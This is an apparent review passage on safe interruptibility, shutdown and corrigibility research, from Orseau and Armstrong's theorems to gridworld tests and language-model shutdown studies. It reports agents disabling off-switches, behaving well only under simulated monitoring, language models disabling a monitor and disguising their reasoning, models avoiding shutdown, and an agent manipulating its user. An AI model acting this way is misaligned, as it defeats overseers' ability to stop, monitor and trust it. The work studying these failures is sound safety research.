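Real environments rarely let an agent go back and try everything again. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also considered an idealised agent that no computer could run, adapted from work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. The agent has a list of all deterministic environments that a program could generate, and it acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen. From time to time it explores at random for a while to rule out wrong candidates.

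They proved that this agent is "weakly" safely interruptible in every environment on the list. The weak version requires the gap between the agent and the best policy, averaged over all steps so far, to shrink to zero, though the gap itself need not. The agent never stops exploring, so it may always have bad stretches, but the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" offers the theorem as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The counterexample is weaker than it sounds. The theorem compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the history the agent has actually produced, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can meet this standard, since the best policy could do no better from there. The designers also placed the interruptions outside every environment on the agent's list, so its models can't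 represent them and it plans as if they did not exist.

### Tests with a button to disable

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of the idea built at DeepMind. A robot on a grid has to walk down a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. On one square of the corridor, it has a 50 per cent chance of being held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by detouring to step on a button that disables the interruption. The researchers scored the robot only on its reward in uninterrupted episodes, where the detour loses points for no benefit, but the robot did not receive this score.

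They trained two neural-network learners for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theorems predicted, but only after the researchers changed the program to record the action the robot carried out instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. Otherwise Rainbow would have learned that its proposed action left the robot in place, and the interruption would again have been part of the environment.

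The layout also helped Rainbow. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to detour to the button or to avoid it. If the button had been on the shortest route, Rainbow would probably have stepped on it. Armstrong's indifferent AI of 2010 had the same fault when it dismantled the explosives for parts.

Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a whole policy and keep whatever earns more, could be made safely interruptible. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that black-box versions of these methods respond to interruptions, because they use only the total reward each policy earns. Langlois and Everitt also ran four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld and on a smaller version of another gridworld from the same suite, in which a robot can drink whisky for a small reward but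 then makes many random moves and struggles to reach the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the 2016 repair | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (policy search) | Yes | No |

Safe interruptibility depends on whether the algorithm values the next step by the action the agent would have chosen or by the one it ended up taking. It doesn't depend on whether the algorithm is on-policy, since the repaired Sarsa still is. The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. An agent that assumes its chosen actions will always be carried out also assumes this when it is about to damage its own controls. Designers can get both cases right only if they decide in advance which disturbances to treat as part of the environment.

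In another of their experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and were stopped every time. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt preferred the agents that kept getting caught because, although those agents earned less reward, they made the flaw obvious.

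### Several learners at once

An agent that ignores its own interruptions may still learn from other agents' interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns to tailgate because it loses less reward by following too closely than by being slowed down. Adam can still override his car, but he becomes afraid to brake even when he needs to because of snow.

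The 2016 definition does not carry over to multiple agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two conditions. The agents must keep exploring everything as θ rises to 1, and, given the current estimates, the state and the actions taken, the next update must not depend on θ. The second condition stops θ from directly affecting each update, but interruptions can still change the final result by making some situations more common than others, and so steer the agents towards one stable outcome where several are possible.

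Agents that observe everyone's actions and learn the value of each combination meet both conditions if they use an update such as Q-learning's, but agents that track only their own actions do not. Suppose two such agents each receive a reward of 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, and interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. The first then learns that playing 0 almost never earns a reward, because the interruptions force a mismatch.

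The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to drop those steps from the data. This does not hide bad outcomes, because for a given state and action, the interruption does not depend on the outcome. The earlier deletion went wrong because it removed episodes based on where the agent's action had led, which hid the bad outcomes.

### The "big red button" and the limits of the result

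The abstract of the 2016 paper mentions an operator who may need to "press the big red button", and some of the press coverage was dramatic. Newsweek wrote that the methods "could one day save the world, or at least humanity, from an AI apocalypse", and TechRadar's *Don't panic* announced a "kill switch" for super-intelligent systems. MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in its newsletter, and El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. Orseau and Armstrong proved that certain learning rules, under certain conditions, do not become biased against interruption. They did not build a switch or run experiments.

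Those guarantees hold only in the limit, and the theorems do not bound how long a bias may last. The button is also unreliable at first. Under one schedule in the paper, the chance of ignoring an interruption falls as c/log t, where t is the number of steps. With c = 1, an agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. The proof allows a much smaller c, but the agent then explores more slowly wherever people often interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the chance of ignoring an interruption could fall faster without losing the guarantees.

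"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves scheduled interruptions unsolved. If a robot will be switched off every night at two o'clock, its owners want it to put down what it is carrying first. According to the paper, this may require "a completely different solution". The difficulty seems to come from the definition of safe interruptibility, which asks the agent to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Armstrong's indifferent agents similarly plan as if the shutdown signal will never get through.

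An agent that learns nothing from an interruption can still be in a poor state to resume. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied simulated drones whose controllers carry a memory of recent observations. After a pilot or safety system temporarily took over, this memory held less usable information, and the drones collided more often once they were back in control. Giving the controller information about the interruption cut these collisions by 74 per cent in the best design. The drones therefore needed information about interruptions, which safe interruptibility keeps out of the learning.

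The most serious gap concerns agents that can foresee an interruption. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, observed that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption. An agent that understands that it runs on a computer with an off-switch can work out, before anyone touches the switch, that it must keep running to get what it wants. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. Q-learning agents on a grid do not reason about their own hardware, so experiments with them do not address this case.

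## How later researchers repaired, replaced or questioned indifference

In the 2015 coin example, the agent could manage the news because it could press its own button. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) distinguishes events an agent can influence from events it can't. It represents an event X by an indicator I_X, which gives each complete history the probability that X happened in it. X is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of I_X is the same for every policy the agent might follow, and riggable otherwise.

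### A robot that hands out wristbands

Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three. At the door, the robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. One time in a hundred, a human checks the person afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

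If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected reward is 149/300 per person, because half of them can buy a drink and fines reduce its reward by 1/300 on average. If it gives everyone a wristband, its expected reward is 99/100, because it gets caught only once in 200 people. So it gives one to every teenager. Either reward alone would lead to the right behaviour, but when the designers add them together, the robot rigs the event that its bar reward depends on.

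Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways to replace a riggable event with an unriggable one. One is the policy counterfactual, which uses what would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. In the bar example, the reward would depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. That depends only on the customer's age, so the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. The robot doesn't have to follow the default policy, which would be a poor one. But the method works badly for a shutdown button, because operators need their actual press to count, and it would count only if it would also have happened under the default policy.

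With the causal counterfactual, the agent's reward still depends on what actually happens. The method uses two unriggable events, one that guarantees X and one that rules it out, whatever the agent does. The agent must never be able to exclude both. In the robot example, a human checks either a customer who is old enough or one who is too young. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink in the first case, loses 1 in the second and gets nothing for serving anyone the human hasn't checked. Since it often can't tell whom the human has checked, it goes by its best estimate of each customer's age.

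Armstrong and O'Rourke don't return to the coin example, but their definitions imply an answer to it. Suppose a random device beyond the agent's reach very occasionally presses the shutdown button or holds it unpressed, and the agent can't distinguish the device's actions from anyone else's. The agent is rewarded under U_S only when the device presses the button, and under U_N only when the device holds it. If the agent sees a press, it can only be rewarded under U_S, so it shuts down. An arm that presses the button after tails wouldn't help the agent, because the device ignores the coin. The agent would also have a reason to keep its subagents stoppable, since no compensatory term cancels the harm they would do after a press.

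### Acting as if an event were impossible

Another theorem in the 2017 paper explains the strange bets that indifferent agents make. If an agent receives its usual reward R when an unriggable event Z doesn't happen and a constant c when it does, it makes the same choices as an R-maximiser that acts as if Z were impossible. The agent can't change the chance of Z, or its reward when Z happens, so only the cases without Z affect its decisions. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair, but receives the same reward after heads whatever it has bet, will bet on tails at any odds, as if it were certain of tails.

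The theorem requires Z to be unriggable. If the agent could influence Z, the constant c would create the same incentives as a fixed reward for shutdown.

Designers can also use this effect deliberately. If the robot's reward is constant whenever no human checks the customer, the robot acts as if a human will check everybody. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, while refusing is worth 0, so the robot refuses.

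Armstrong and O'Rourke kept a compensatory term like that of 2015 for changes of goal, but noted that an agent would lose nothing by deleting it. They suggested subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of what the agent expects under its new goal, for some small ε. This would also affect subagents. In the earlier illustration, unstoppable machinery saved the agent 0.01 and had a value of −1,000 after a press. With ε = 0.001, the agent would lose 1 unit after a press if it had used the machinery, so it would choose stoppable software if the chance of a press were above 1 per cent. The drawback is that the agent would have a small incentive to cause presses when it expects to do well under the new goal, and to prevent them when it expects to do badly.

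Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguished indifference from corrigibility, in which an agent actively helps people guide it towards better rewards. They hoped further research would achieve corrigibility.

### When an indifferent agent stays stoppable

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what else must be true for an indifferent agent to be safe to shut down. They wanted the agent to be obedient, so that it and its subagents stop on request. It should also keep its user vigilant, so that the user asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and it should be cautious, so that stopping it does no harm on average. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

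They proved that indifference, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, produces a weak form of this combination under four conditions:

1. An agent that plans as if no shutdown request will come still leaves its user vigilant.
2. Whatever such an agent does first, it can still obey a shutdown request afterwards.
3. Every instruction has some chance of being given, whatever the agent does.
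4. Shutting down does no harm on average, whatever the agent has done.

Unstoppable subagents break the second condition. Once the agent has built them, it cannot obey, and the penalty comes too late to affect what it builds.

Assuming the first condition means assuming much of what designers would want to prove. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the user helps the agent with its normal task, but also sometimes stops the user from requesting a shutdown they want. The indifferent agent manipulates the user and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The user's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Indifference doesn't remove the agent's incentive to manipulate the user, because that incentive comes from the task rather than from avoiding shutdown.

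Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, relaxes the second condition. The agent adds up how well it would do its task if something outside its control set the instruction to "continue" and how well it would shut down if the instruction were instead set to "shut down". It gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it has to prepare for both possibilities, so it avoids building unstoppable subagents as long as some obedient policy exists. The agent still manipulates the user in the example above. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm constrains the agent to be obedient, vigilant and cautious. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the user's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it.

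In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) treated the agent's reward function as part of the world the agent models, where other things can alter it. Holtman proved that a version of the compensatory term then meets all five desiderata set out in 2015, unless the world contains forces that can overpower or bribe the agent. Holtman also reported a later counterexample, in which an agent meets all five desiderata but is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

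One LessWrong commenter recently argued that indifference, with a known tweak to prevent managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes by the expected difference in travel time from where he is standing. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. He has no reason to influence the button, and he can't use it to cancel a setback, because the payment depends on his actual position. The argument seems right for this narrow problem, but the commenter also noted that Bob won't give up even a second to take a route that keeps him close to both places. For the same reason, an indifferent agent may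 neglect to keep its subagents stoppable.

### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

In "Corrigibility Transformation" (2025, revised August 2026), Hudson lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent updates in other ways. Hudson scores each action by the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes that action and refuses all updates. The agent receives this score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

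Suppose reaching a target directly is worth 10, reaching it after a detour to disable the off-switch is worth 9, and accepting shutdown adds a bonus of 1. The direct route then scores 11 if the agent accepts shutdown and 10 if it refuses, while the detour scores 10 if it accepts and 9 if it refuses. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and lets people stop it on the way. It considers only the score for its current action, which it receives before carrying the action out, so it can't increase its score by surviving longer or tampering with its goal.

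Hudson acknowledges that this agent, like Armstrong's, has no reason to avoid actions that happen to prevent updates without leaving it worse off. An extension penalises actions that create incorrigible subagents, but someone has to identify those actions first.

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld where the agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, only one of which was an authorised channel. In the two layouts where the authorised tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted its shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs. These rates were close to the maximum because the tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. The advantage was smaller in a second gridworld, about picking fruit, where a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well.

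Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson's prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, as intended, because the method leaves the original goal alone. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, which is easier than acquiring one through training.

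Hudson criticizes "Safely Interruptible Agents" for defining a corrigible policy instead of a corrigible goal. Hudson also objects, much as Yudkowsky had, that the paper doesn't cover agents whose models include themselves and their off-switch. Hudson's method is meant to work for such agents.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In 2024 Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. To remove such preferences, he proposed an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, so it has no reason to give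 anything up to run longer.

Hudson objects that such an agent can perform worse and isn't reliably corrigible. Because the agent compares long trajectories only with other long ones, it may plan as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when its chance of surviving is tiny.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, illustrates the performance cost with gridworld agents that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained to choose at random between short and long trajectories. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary learner presses the button. The trained agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would let it collect. Cullen and colleagues still count it as fully "useful" because they compare the coins it collects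 with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. They acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

### How hard is the problem?

Thorstad thinks researchers may be accepting such drawbacks without good reason. He asks whether it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. The usual argument that it is hard is that survival helps an agent achieve almost any goal. But an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

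He makes a similar objection to Thornley's theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when its owner asks. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes may be unwilling to manipulate the button once they have asked it to stop. It may also take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful.

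This does not show that the problem is easy, because Armstrong designed indifference for an AI whose motives nobody understands, and the designers of such an AI can't assume that it cares about their wishes. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who treat the theorems as proof that future agents will resist shutdown, since those people still have to show that the agents would care so little about what their designers want.

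Tests on language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A clear instruction to allow it almost eliminated this in two of them, but the third needed much stronger wording. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, the resistance disappeared once the models were told how to comply or why they were being shut down. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded computing tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. In three settings where the models could check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases. Most complied less often when they couldn't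 check, and some kept working even after confirming a request. Outright resistance therefore seems uncommon in these tests, but clear instructions don't always eliminate it, and low rates on routine work are weak evidence of what an agent would do in a catastrophe.

### Armstrong on the limits of corrigibility

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) also questioned whether designers can specify corrigibility without first working out human values. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who used the word broadly to mean that an AI helps its user and keeps the user in control.

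Armstrong compares the AI to the valet of an ageing billionaire who wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. A valet who puts flattering pictures of one nephew on top is clearly manipulating him. But if the billionaire asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, whether the valet emphasises administrative costs, health or animals will shape what the billionaire comes to value. The billionaire's present values don't determine which of these the valet should emphasise.

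An AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation wouldn't need threats, false information or other obvious tricks, so forbidding them wouldn't be enough. Armstrong concluded that strong corrigibility has to be judged by its results, which requires some account of what the person ought to end up believing and valuing. Once designers have that account, he argued, corrigibility adds little. He still thought moderate versions could be useful on the way to safe AI.

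Christiano replied that corrigibility depends on what the AI is trying to do. If a user asked an AI with a hidden aim what it wanted from a conversation, the AI would have to lie, and further questions would probably expose the lie. Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire to write his will. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that an honest AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy might persuade its user of something false without either of them noticing. Christiano agreed that corrigibility would not solve this problem, which he considered a lower priority.

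Armstrong's argument concerns this broad kind of help more than the shutdown button, which involves a much simpler instruction.
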